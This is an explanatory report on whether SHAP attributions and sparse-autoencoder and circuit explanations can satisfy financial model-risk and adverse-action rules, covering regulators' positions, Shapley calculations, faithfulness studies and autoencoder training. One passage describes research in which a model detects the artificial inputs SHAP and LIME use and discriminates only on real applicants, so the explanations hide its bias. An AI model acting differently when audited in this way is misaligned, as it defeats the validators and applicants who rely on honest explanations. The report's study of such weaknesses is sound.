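# Whether sparse-feature and circuit explanations can meet financial model risk and explainability rules

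## What financial firms must explain, and two ways of explaining a model

Banks and other lenders use models to turn data about a customer into an estimate, usually of the chance that the customer will fail to repay. The model may be a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand, or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Either kind can be wrong, or be used for a purpose it wasn't designed for. *Model risk* is the potential for harm to a bank from decisions based on wrong or misused models, and regulators in several countries have issued guidance on managing it. In many places, consumer law also requires lenders to give reasons when they turn down an applicant. Managing model risk and giving reasons both require someone to explain how the model got from the data to the result.

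Banks today mostly explain a model's output by attributing it to *input variables*, such as income or card utilisation (the share of a credit limit that the customer has drawn). SHAP is the best-known method. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have developed another kind of explanation, based on *sparse features* and *circuits*. Sparse features are directions in a network's internal activity that often match a nameable concept, and circuits are connected internal parts that together produce a behaviour. Whether such explanations would suffice in finance depends on who wants the explanation, what kind of model the decision relies on, and how binding the rule is.

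### Three audiences

The most technical audience is a bank's validators and the supervisors who examine the bank. *Validation* is the check, by people able to challenge the developers, that a model performs as expected and that the bank knows its limits. It includes a review of *conceptual soundness*, which covers the model's design, assumptions, data and construction. For this work, the pattern across thousands of decisions matters more than any single decision. For example, validators may check whether the estimated risk falls as income rises, and whether it still does so for the self-employed. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), calls explaining such patterns global explainability and says it most concerns developers, validators and regulators. The paper reports that FINMA, the Swiss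 financial supervisor, looks harder at applications whose decisions a firm has to justify to clients, auditors or FINMA itself. FINMA wants to understand what drives these applications and how they behave under different conditions.

A loan officer or fraud investigator who works with the system needs only to judge whether to follow its output in a particular case. A column of numbers does not help much with that. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk explanations, notes that neither loan officers nor applicants read such columns, and that a growing number of researchers therefore use a language model to turn the numbers into prose.

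An applicant cares about one decision, and knowing the reasons for it lets them correct an error in the data, contest a refusal that looks discriminatory, or change something before applying again. Technical detail can make those reasons harder to understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a layperson may learn more from a counterfactual, which states the smallest change that would have altered the result. For example, the bank would have approved the mortgage if the average debt had been 15% lower. They also cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, and a sophisticated model has many times that number. An explanation short enough for an applicant will therefore leave out most of what a validator is looking for.

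### The models in use

The traditional credit model is the scorecard. It assigns points for each input variable, usually with weights from a statistical method called logistic regression, and the lender bases its decision on the total. The table of points shows how each input affects the total, so the model needs no separate explanation.

Gradient-boosted trees are harder to read. Each tree sorts applicants by yes-or-no questions, such as whether card utilisation exceeds 80%, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. One tree is easy to follow, but a lender's model may add up the outputs of hundreds. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, such models now dominate credit benchmarks, and their lead over logistic regression is too large for lenders to give up. But complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones, according to a joint report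 by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic units, and the numbers those units produce are the network's internal activity. A large language model is a very big neural network that learns from text to predict the next word or word fragment. It normally picks at random among the likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers, which is a problem for anyone who has to reproduce a decision.

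Some of the most direct evidence on how banks use AI in credit decisions comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. According to an ECB speech of February 2026, more than 85% of those banks use AI in some form, but that figure covers every purpose. In mid-2025 the ECB held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that none of them used generative AI for this, and that the banks gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons. People made the decisions with the model's support, except on some small retail loans. At some banks, though, the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked.

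*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes the same workshops and also reports which types of model the banks used. These were mainly tree-based models, for both credit scoring and fraud detection, while neural networks were used mainly for fraud detection. The paper warns against generalising from so few banks. The information also came from the banks themselves, and the ECB did not assess it.

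*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 54% of financial firms responding to a global survey were piloting or using AI for credit risk and underwriting. Adoption was 75% for classical machine learning and 71% for generative AI, but these figures cover use for any purpose, so the survey does not show how many firms use language models to make lending decisions.

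Banks seem to have used language models for tasks around the credit decision before using them to make the decision itself. Crosman (2026), in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, describes an agent at the bank TD that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), a trade-press article, banks let AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. An officer who relies on a drafted memo decides partly on what it contains and what it leaves out, so a validator has reason to ask how the tool produced the text. The ECB's workshops took place more than a year ago, and their finding on generative AI may not hold for long.

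### Explanations from inputs and explanations from inside

An explanation in terms of input variables divides a model's output among its inputs. SHAP does this using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 12% chance of default, while the average for the *reference population*, the set of cases against which SHAP compares the applicant, is 5%. SHAP splits the seven-point difference into contributions that add up to it, perhaps five points for high card utilisation, three for a short credit history, and minus one for a good income. In its general form, SHAP requires only the ability to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs, not access to its internals, so it works on nearly any model.

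A *feature-level explanation* starts from the internal activity of a neural network. Tatsat and Shater (2025), quantitative analysts at Barclays, set out the approach for finance in *Beyond the Black Box*. Networks represent more concepts than they have units, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network, learns to rewrite the network's activity as a sum of a few sparse features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. For example, when a language model gets a question about the capital of France, features for the French flag, the Eiffel Tower and wine become active. Researchers can then trace how features and other parts connect into a circuit. They can also carry out an *intervention*, in which they change a feature and observe whether the output changes. For a language model that reads loan files, the explanation might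 be that a feature for missed payments was strongly active and that switching it off changed the output from "decline" to "approve".

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use two terms that roughly fit this division. They define explainability as an answer to why a model produced an output, and interpretability as an answer to how it produced that output internally. The usage is not settled, and they note that the US standards agency NIST assigns "how" and "why" the other way round.

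The word "feature" causes even more confusion. To a credit modeller, a feature is an input variable. The ECB's workshop report uses the word this way when it mentions banks that break a model's output down into "feature-level (input variable) contributions", the kind of result SHAP gives. To an interpretability researcher, a feature is something the network has learned and encodes in its internal activity. Tatsat and Shater define it this way in a footnote, but elsewhere in the same paper they write of "input features" in the credit modeller's sense. Two people in a validation meeting could agree that a model has a "feature-level explanation" and mean entirely different documents. Here, "input variable" always means the data that go in, and "sparse feature" always means the direction inside the network.

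Sparse-feature methods also require a neural network's internal activity, which is a major limit in lending. A scorecard only adds up points, and boosted trees only apply thresholds and add up the results, so neither has any such activity for an autoencoder to rewrite. Sparse-feature explanations are therefore unavailable for the tree-based models that the ECB's banks mainly used in credit scoring. The natural candidates for these methods are the neural networks in fraud detection and the language models that read documents and write memos.

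The bank must also be able to record the neural network's activity. It can do this with a network it trained itself or with an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, but generally not with a closed model it rents from a provider. This limit affects many firms. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 63% of financial firms run internal workflows on foundation models (large general-purpose models) from outside suppliers, and that OpenAI was the most common supplier.

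Explanations from inputs are weaker for free text, which is where sparse features might help. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), a study with a mortgage-approval setting, observes that many existing explanation methods assume a table with clearly defined columns, which a letter from an employer doesn't have. An analyst can still divide a model's output among the words of the letter, but a score for the word "temporary" alone is a poor substitute for a score for the concept "income from temporary work".

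### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds right to the person who receives it, and *faithful* to the degree that it reports what drove the model's output. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because she has used nearly all of her card limit, but her refusal letter gives her short time in her present job as the reason. A loan officer would find that reason plausible, but it isn't faithful. If she responds by staying in the job for another year and leaves her card balance unchanged, she will be refused again.

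Language models make this sort of mistake when they write up credit decisions. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) measured how accurately several of them put SHAP results into words. On German Credit, a public data set of loan applications, GPT-4o mini (an older, small OpenAI model) ranked the applicant's checking-account status first whatever its SHAP rank, apparently because people in lending would expect to see it first. A larger Mistral model reported 90% of the input values correctly but only 81% of the directions (for or against the applicant) and 72% of the ranks. Having no checking account, having no or unknown savings and having a "critical" credit history all sound bad, but SHAP showed that the credit model counted them in the applicant's favour. The language models often wrote the opposite, and these three values accounted for 43% of the direction errors on this data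 set.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) found that when the language model has to rank what mattered without seeing SHAP's ranking, the two rankings generally agree poorly. Both studies compare the language model's output with SHAP or a similar method, so they measure agreement with another explanation. A narrative could match SHAP perfectly and still mislead if SHAP misrepresents the credit model, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list among the known risks of such methods.

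The evidence is better for language models' explanations of their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's answers more accurately after reading its explanations, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The explanations therefore carry real information, but they left about two thirds of the errors uncorrected, which makes them weak support for a refusal letter.

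The main reason to hope for more from sparse features is that interventions can test a claimed cause directly. But as Tatsat and Shater describe, a second AI model typically names each feature based on the texts where it is most active, and a name like "missed payments" can be plausible but wrong, just as a sentence in a letter can.

### What it means to satisfy a rule

Some rules are legally binding. A US lender that takes *adverse action*, meaning that it refuses credit or makes its terms worse for the customer, must state the *principal reasons*, the specific main factors behind the decision. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Compliance with rules like these depends on whether an explanation contains what the text requires, and a lender that gets it wrong may face penalties or claims from customers.

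Much of what banks call model risk rules is guidance, which sets out a supervisor's expectations but isn't binding in the way a statute is. The consequences of departing from it depend on the supervisor. Guidance also tends to be vague about explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US as they stood in 2025, and found that only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. In the others it was implicit in the provisions on documentation, validation and the board's understanding of its models. Authorities that define explainability do so differently. US agencies have described it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which suits SHAP well. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority refers to how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which leaves more room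 for explanations of a model's internals, provided that somebody can put them in ordinary words. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also expect that a supervisor's verdict will often be "yes, to a certain extent" rather than a plain yes or no.

Custom has the least formal force, though it shapes much of what banks do day to day. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, fitting the best-performing model and then explaining it with SHAP or a similar tool is close to a default in credit risk management. Yet the ECB found that its 13 banks had no common understanding of what explainability means in practice. A bank that follows custom can point to its peers when a validator questions its choice of method. That will not help it against an applicant if the law requires the true reasons and the method produced the wrong ones.

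## SHAP in credit scoring, and whether regulators have accepted it

Lenders use SHAP widely, but regulators have not approved it, so sparse-feature explanations have no settled standard to meet. In its statements on explaining refusals, the US consumer regulator does not mention SHAP, and it tolerates this kind of method only if the lender can show that it is accurate. Showing that is hard, partly because SHAP's results depend on choices that its formula leaves to the lender.

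### How SHAP divides a prediction

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised his rule in 1953 for players who win a sum together and have to share it, when what each player adds depends on who else is playing. In a credit model, the players are the input variables, and the sum to share is the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and that of the reference population. The share of input variable k is:

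φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

The sum (Σ) runs over every group S of input variables that leaves out k, including the empty group. There are n input variables, and |S| is the number in S. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the variables in S take the applicant's values and the rest keep values from the reference population. The second bracket is therefore the change in predicted risk when k also switches to the applicant's value.

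The first bracket is a weight. Suppose we switch the variables one at a time, in every possible order. There are n! orders (for three variables, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6), and the weight reflects how often exactly the variables in S switch before k. The share φ(k) is the average effect of switching k over all the orders.

Two variables have two possible orders, each with a weight of one half. The table compares one applicant, whose predicted risk of default is 40%, with two reference populations.

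| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at the reference values | 10% | 8% |
| With the applicant's card utilisation alone | 16% | 20% |
| With the applicant's late payments alone | 20% | 14% |
| With both | 40% | 40% |
| Share of utilisation | 13 points | 19 points |
| Share of late payments | 17 points | 13 points |

Against population A, utilisation adds 6 points if it switches first (from 10% to 16%) and 20 if it switches second (from 20% to 40%), so its share is the average, 13. Late payments add 10 or 24, which averages 17. The shares add up to the 30-point gap, and a refusal letter would list late payments first. For the same applicant, model and prediction, but against population B, utilisation adds 12 or 26 points and late payments add 6 or 20, so the letter would list utilisation first.

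Both results are correct, but they compare this applicant with different groups, A and B, and the formula does not determine which group a lender should use. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), written at the US bank Wells Fargo, describes a common practice of comparing a refused applicant with someone who has close to the best possible values, and suggests that a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. The most helpful comparison for the applicant may be the nearest point at which the model would have approved the application, but that point differs between applicants, and the approval boundary is itself an estimate.

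*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) also favours a reference close to the approval line, because a refusal notice has to explain why the lender said no rather than yes. The official commentary on the US rule gives applicants who only just passed and all applicants as two example benchmarks. Two lenders could therefore both follow the commentary and give the same person different first reasons.

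Lenders also have to decide what v(S) means in practice. The original form of SHAP averages the model's output over a reference population, which takes so long with many variables that software relies on shortcuts. Nair and colleagues prefer Baseline Shapley, which uses a single reference applicant instead. For n variables it needs only 2^n runs of the model, which they consider manageable for up to about 20 variables.

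### From contributions to ranked reasons

To write a refusal notice, a lender sorts the contributions, keeps the largest ones that raised the risk, and translates each into a *reason code*, a standard phrase such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". US rules discourage giving more than four. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study with the non-profit research group FinRegLab, Blattner and Spiess (2023) say this translation is often automated but depends on each lender's judgement. A model may have separate input variables for 30-day, 60-day and 90-day mortgage arrears, which the applicant sees as one problem. The more variables a model has, the more detail is lost when the lender reduces its behaviour to four phrases.

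Correlated variables cause a problem before the translation begins, because SHAP mixes the applicant's values with reference values. If one variable counts overdue accounts and another records the amount overdue, some of the mixtures describe a person with a large overdue amount but no overdue accounts. The training data contains no one like that, so the model's output for such a person is unreliable. Nair and colleagues therefore recommend switching strongly correlated variables together and giving the group one joint share.

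They illustrate this with a neural network trained on simulated credit-card data with ten input variables. For one refused applicant, with an 86% predicted chance of default, the largest single contributions were accounts overdue in the past year (31% of the gap), the amount overdue (29%), credit age (27%) and accounts overdue in the past six months (17%). Three of these four measure arrears. After they merged the ten variables into five groups, arrears accounted for 76% and credit age for 30%, while debt balances counted slightly in the applicant's favour. The grouped version is easier to explain, and arrears take up only one of the four available reasons instead of three.

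Grouping loses some information, however. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts input variables into six groups and calculates the shares exactly, with 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant. The paper notes that a large share for the revolving credit group does not show whether the problem is high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. The shares can also be exact even if the lender chose an unsuitable reference.

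Interactions between variables raise a more basic question about what a "main" reason is. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to her risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other variables are. The Shapley rule splits the joint effect equally, so history and utilisation get 2 each, and a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilisation would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either problem on the notice. If the credit bureau had recorded her utilisation wrongly, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

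Ranking each variable by the effect of correcting it alone doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two things is wrong, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify its treatment of shared effects by the purpose of the notice, and they offer no general rule to replace Shapley's.

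### What regulators have said

In 2020, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, published an encouraging blog post on the subject, *Innovation spotlight*. The bureau told lenders that the existing rules had some flexibility, and it expected industry to develop more tools to explain complex decisions accurately. The post did not name SHAP or any other method. The bureau also listed the accuracy of explanation methods among the areas it wanted to explore, especially for deep learning and complex combinations of models, so the post is hardly a finding that such methods were accurate enough.

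The post mentions a no-action letter to Upstart, a company that uses machine learning in credit decisions. In such a letter, an agency tells a company that it does not intend to act against a described practice. This letter went to only one company, and the post does not present it as approval of an explanation method. The CFPB later added a notice to the top of the archived post, stating that the post's account of the rules is incomplete and that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot give accurate reasons.

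By then the bureau had taken a firmer position. Its 2022 circular accepted that lenders might use *post-hoc* methods, which explain a model after it is built, but said that lenders had to validate the accuracy of those methods. SHAP is a post-hoc method. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes how examiners applied this to car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand input variables. The lenders had not checked that their processes for choosing reasons were accurate, and the examiners directed them to test and validate those processes. The lenders responded with validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing in January 2025. The document does not name the lenders' methods or report that any passed.

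The CFPB withdrew its circulars later in 2025, as part of a wider withdrawal of guidance. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this did not change the statute or the official commentary on reasons for refusal. US lenders must therefore still give accurate reasons, but they no longer have the text that expressly discussed post-hoc methods.

Singh and colleagues report that most euro-area banks in the ECB's workshops used explainability tools to monitor their models, but the ECB's report on the workshops does not mention SHAP or endorse any method. The paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which does not supervise banks, discusses SHAP mainly to point out its weaknesses.

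None of these documents formally approves SHAP, which would take a rule or official commentary that lists it as an acceptable method or rules out penalties for lenders who use it. The CFPB's statements are closer to conditional tolerance, under which lenders may use a post-hoc method if they can show that it works on their own model.

The evidence for customary use of SHAP is much stronger. *Explainable AI for Financial Risk Management* (Bowden, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) surveys studies that apply Shapley values to peer-to-peer lending, corporate distress, racial discrimination in loan decisions and the fairness of lending to small British firms. Wells Fargo applied for a patent on a procedure like the one Nair and colleagues proposed.

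*SHARC* (2026), a paper on explaining banks' capital requirements, asserts that SHAP's mathematical properties "correspond directly" to what regulatory audits require. This is an argument about what auditors should want, not evidence that any supervisor has agreed. One of those properties is that the contributions add up exactly to the total. In the example above, they do so against both populations, but the first reason still changes depending on which population is used.

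### How accurate the explanations are

A lender that has to validate its explanations needs a way to test them. The study by Blattner and Spiess is among the most thorough attempts in lending, and seven technology companies that sell tools for building or explaining models took part. The researchers used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, with 652 input variables, to build four models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, a larger one, and a gradient-boosted tree model. They then drew 3,000 credit-card applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10% and treated them as rejected. Five of the companies named four drivers of each rejection, and the researchers produced four more sets of drivers with free software.

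Apart from SHAP, the main method in the study was LIME. LIME creates slightly altered copies of an applicant, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients show which variables matter near this applicant. The method works better the closer the real model is to linear around that applicant.

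One test looked for a "neighbour", another applicant who closely matched the rejected one on the four named drivers. If those drivers explain the rejection, the model should reject the neighbour too. The two complex models accepted only 4% of neighbours when the drivers came from SHAP tools that ranked variables by how much they raised the risk. They accepted 28% with LIME, and 33% when the researchers picked four variables at random. SHAP tools that ranked variables by the size of their contribution, whether for or against the applicant, did less well, and the models accepted 24% of neighbours with one of them. Such a ranking can list an applicant's strengths among the reasons for refusing her.

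Another test changed each named driver in the applicant's favour. With the better SHAP tools, the predicted risk on complex models fell by 4 percentage points on average, and about 13% of the rejected applicants moved below the 10% threshold. With LIME, the predicted risk rose slightly on average. LIME did better on the logistic regression, where its drivers lowered the risk by 12 points and SHAP's lowered it by 7. This is roughly what one would expect, since LIME approximates a model by a straight line and a logistic regression is already close to one.

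These results support SHAP over LIME for complex models and show that choices such as how to handle the sign matter a great deal. They do not show that SHAP found the true principal reasons. As Blattner and Spiess acknowledge, those reasons are unknown in real data, so they could only compare the tools with each other and with simple benchmarks. The data provider had masked the variables' names, so they could not test the translation into reason codes. The models were also less refined than those lenders put into production. The project's funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard philanthropy.

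The tools' lists also differed more than you would expect from their scores. On complex models, two of the better SHAP tools agreed on average on only 1.8 of the four drivers for the same applicant and model, and two LIME tools agreed on 0.3. Grouping the variables into broader categories raised the SHAP tools' agreement to about 2.3, and much of the remaining disagreement was between correlated variables. Still, if different lists can pass the same test, passing it does not prove that a list contains *the* main reasons.

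Data scientists in other fields have this problem too. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, and interviewed practitioners. The methods often disagreed about which variables mattered most, in what order and sometimes in which direction, and the practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. *No silver bullet for AI explainability*, a trade article, describes a neural network that predicts credit-card default. A method that measured each variable's relevance picked out gender, education and marital status, while one that measured the effect of small changes picked out late payments. The researchers recommended using several methods together. That may help a validator, but a lender needs a single list of reasons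 for a refusal letter.

Direct measures of faithfulness can conflict, so they do not settle the matter either. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for three common measures. Two of them are *sufficiency*, which measures whether the named inputs are enough to produce the prediction by themselves, and *comprehensiveness*, which measures whether removing those inputs overturns the prediction. Suppose that either a bankruptcy or a recent default is enough for a refusal, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse without the bankruptcy.

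#### Stability

Validators also expect an explanation method to give similar results when nothing important has changed. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) ranked input variables by SHAP on 30 samples of 200 cases each and measured the agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. A gradient-boosted tree model scored 0.99. Two kinds of neural network scored about 0.50, which is too low to rely on for model documentation by the paper's own cut-offs. No regulator set those cut-offs. The experiment used a different version of SHAP for each type of model, so it cannot show how much of the instability came from the networks and how much from the approximations used to explain them.

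Credit data pose a further difficulty because defaults are rare. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragán (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Imbalanced Credit Scoring Datasets*, made defaults progressively rarer in data on British mortgages and found that both SHAP and LIME explanations became less stable. Stable explanations are therefore harder to get for a prime mortgage portfolio, where few borrowers default, than for a subprime one. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports that, across repeated runs of a credit-card default model, the consistency of a variable's SHAP values depended on how important the variable was. A validator who checks only average stability could miss these differences between variables.

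SHAP explanations for individual applicants may be unstable because the model itself is unstable. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows people of nearly the same age for whom SHAP finds that age raised the prediction in some cases and lowered it in others. The SHAP values of similar people can be stable only if the model's predictions for them are stable, and a lender usually has no guarantee of that. Two applicants in almost the same position may therefore compare their letters and find that the same fact helped one and hurt the other.

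#### Manipulation and mathematical limits

A lender could also deliberately make SHAP explanations misleading. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the artificial mixtures of values that both methods rely on. They trained a detector to distinguish these mixtures from real people. Their model discriminated, for instance by race or sex, when a case was classified as real, and used a harmless variable when it was classified as artificial. The explanations then largely reported the harmless variable. A bank's own validators have some protection against this because they can read the code, but an examiner or a bank that receives only the outputs of a vendor's model has much less.

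Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found a limit that also affects honest users. They studied methods, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the total and whose explanation for a sum of models is the sum of the explanations for each model. If the model is flexible enough, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some simple questions, such as whether a small increase in an input variable would raise or lower the output.

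For example, suppose that a model's predicted risk rises with card utilisation up to 80% and then dips slightly. An applicant at 95% gets a large SHAP contribution for utilisation because her predicted risk is far above that of most people, who use much less of their limits. If she pays down her balance to 85%, her predicted risk goes up. The SHAP value was a correct comparison with the population, but it was not a reliable guide to the effect of a small change. This matters because applicants may well read the reasons in a refusal letter as advice, and validators may want to know how the model responds when the economy shifts everyone's circumstances a little.

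The theorem concerns flexible models in general, so a particular credit model may behave much better. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, SHAP values become informative when they come with a guarantee of stability in the applicant's neighbourhood. SHAP does not supply that guarantee, so the lender has to establish it. Even with the guarantee, according to the paper, a plot of SHAP values against a variable can mislead if that variable interacts with others.

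### What defenders of SHAP reply

Much of this criticism concerns careless use, some of which lenders can fix. If a lender sets its reference population in advance and writes down why, it no longer appears to be picking comparisons to get convenient reasons, and anyone can reproduce its results. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook, observes that most practitioners never specify the reference, so this would be an improvement. The lender still has to defend its choice. People just above the approval line seem to be the best-supported choice for refusal notices, but a validator studying the whole portfolio may have good reason to prefer another population.

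TreeSHAP uses the yes-or-no structure of decision trees to calculate contributions exactly, which avoids the random error that sampling introduces. This may partly explain the steady rankings for trees in the fraud study. The banks in the ECB's workshops mainly used trees for credit scoring, so this advantage applies to much of current practice. The results still depend on the choice of reference and on how joint effects are split, because both are part of the definition of what TreeSHAP calculates.

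Zest AI (2025), which sells credit models and took part in the FinRegLab study, distinguishes its methods from what it calls problematic post-hoc ones. It says that both science and law support using its methods to explain credit refusals, a conclusion in which it has an obvious interest. It cites its own experiment and accuses established competitors of trying to push the industry towards interpretable models. The FinRegLab study shows that the quality of tools varies widely, but it published the companies' results anonymously, so it cannot be used to confirm any one company's claims about itself.

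Lenders can also make explanations more dependable by restricting the model. Nair and colleagues argue that every credit model should be *monotone* where experts expect it, so that, for example, predicted risk never falls as the number of overdue accounts rises. A monotone model cannot produce the dip in the utilisation example. The restriction need not reduce accuracy. On their simulated data, the monotone neural network had a 0.797 chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, compared with 0.787 for the unrestricted network.

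They also want predictions to change smoothly, and they criticise trees because a tree's output jumps at each threshold. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of a threshold can get different results, which is hard to justify to the one who was refused. Combining many trees makes the jumps smaller but doesn't remove them. They therefore consider some other models easier to explain than trees, even though exact SHAP values are easiest to compute for trees.

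The most thorough reply is to choose a model that needs no added explanation. The textbook cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in support of scorecards and similar models, which a regulator can check line by line. In an *additive* model, each input variable has its own curve, and the prediction is the sum of the curves' heights at the input values. The model has no joint effects to split, so the order in which variables are switched doesn't matter and the Shapley calculation reduces to subtraction. Some newer designs allow a few interactions between pairs of variables, which an analyst can still plot and inspect.

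How much this reduces accuracy is disputed. In the FinRegLab study, the logistic regression scored 0.820 on the same measure of ranking accuracy, and the best tree models scored 0.871. The participating companies contributed six models, all of which scored at least 0.844. One used only 20 input variables and a design meant to be interpretable, and another was a tree model with monotone restrictions. These two therefore beat the logistic regression and lost at most about half of the complex models' advantage over it. The researchers did not set out to test interpretable models, and a carefully built scorecard might have done better than their logistic regression.

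Lenders have to choose a reference group even when they use a scorecard. Suppose a scorecard deducts 3 points for every ten percentage points of card utilisation and 10 points for each late payment, and an applicant has 90% utilisation and two late payments. Compared with a group that averages 30% utilisation and no late payments, she loses 18 points for utilisation and 20 for late payments. Compared with a group that averages 10% utilisation and half a late payment, she loses 24 and 15, so utilisation replaces late payments as the first reason. Lenders had to make this choice long before SHAP, and they would still have to make it if they replaced SHAP.

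These remedies all assume a table of input variables, so they offer little help with a language model that reads free text.

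## How sparse features and circuits explain a model, and how reliable they are

When a language model reads free text instead of a table of input variables, sparse features describe its internal activity in terms a loan officer might recognise. Researchers have used them to make discoveries about how models work. However, the method leaves part of a model's output unexplained, produces different features when researchers repeat the training, and can give features convincing but wrong labels. A bank can therefore rely on it more safely to decide what to test than to prove why a model refused someone.

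### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers, which every layer updates. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it takes little computing power to run, each list has 768 numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a model's individual units, or *neurons*, do not each stand for one concept, contrary to researchers' early hopes.

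With more concepts than neurons, a network represents each concept as a *direction*, a particular combination of values across many neurons, and the directions overlap. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts:

- missed payments: 1 and 0
- overtime pay: −0.5 and 0.87
- rent arrears: −0.5 and −0.87

A value of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean either overtime pay or rent arrears. Reading both neurons shows which one it is, as long as the file mentions only one of the three concepts. If all three appear with equal strength, their values add up to zero, and the file looks the same as one that mentions none of them. The scheme works because most passages mention only a few concepts, and a sparse autoencoder relies on the same fact to separate the concepts again.

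### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record its activity at one layer. Leask and colleagues used 300 million tokens. The autoencoder then processes each recorded list of numbers in two steps:

encoder: z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the recorded list, and z is a much longer list with one number for each sparse feature, which gives that feature's activity. The function σ turns negative values into zero, so most features can be off. The decoder rebuilds the original list as x̂. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activity. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b, called *biases*, to make this total as small as possible:

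loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z(i)

The first term is the squared difference between the real activity and the rebuilt version. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which grows with feature activity and is weighted by λ. If λ is zero, the autoencoder can copy x perfectly with features that no one can interpret. If λ is very high, few features are active and the copy is poor. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what these tools are good for, also describes a common alternative called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

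The training loss does not measure whether features match human concepts. Researchers hope that the sparse description with the lowest loss will also be the one that people find natural. It often is, but Leask and colleagues show how the two can differ. A small autoencoder might describe coloured shapes with six features, three for colours and three for shapes, so that a blue square activates two. An autoencoder with nine features can have one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty is lower with the nine combinations, although most people would say that colour and shape are the basic concepts.

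### Labels and interventions

Training produces numbered features, which a second AI model usually names. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. A language model reads ten documents that range from no feature activity to strong activity, then describes the feature in at most 20 words. The model then reads 50 documents and guesses from the description alone how strongly the feature responds to each. The description's score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

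A good score shows that a label predicts when a feature is active, but not that the feature affects the output. An intervention can test whether it does, for example by setting the feature's activity to zero and letting the remaining layers run as usual. *circuit-tracer*, a free software package available on PyPI, lets users set features to any value and see the result.

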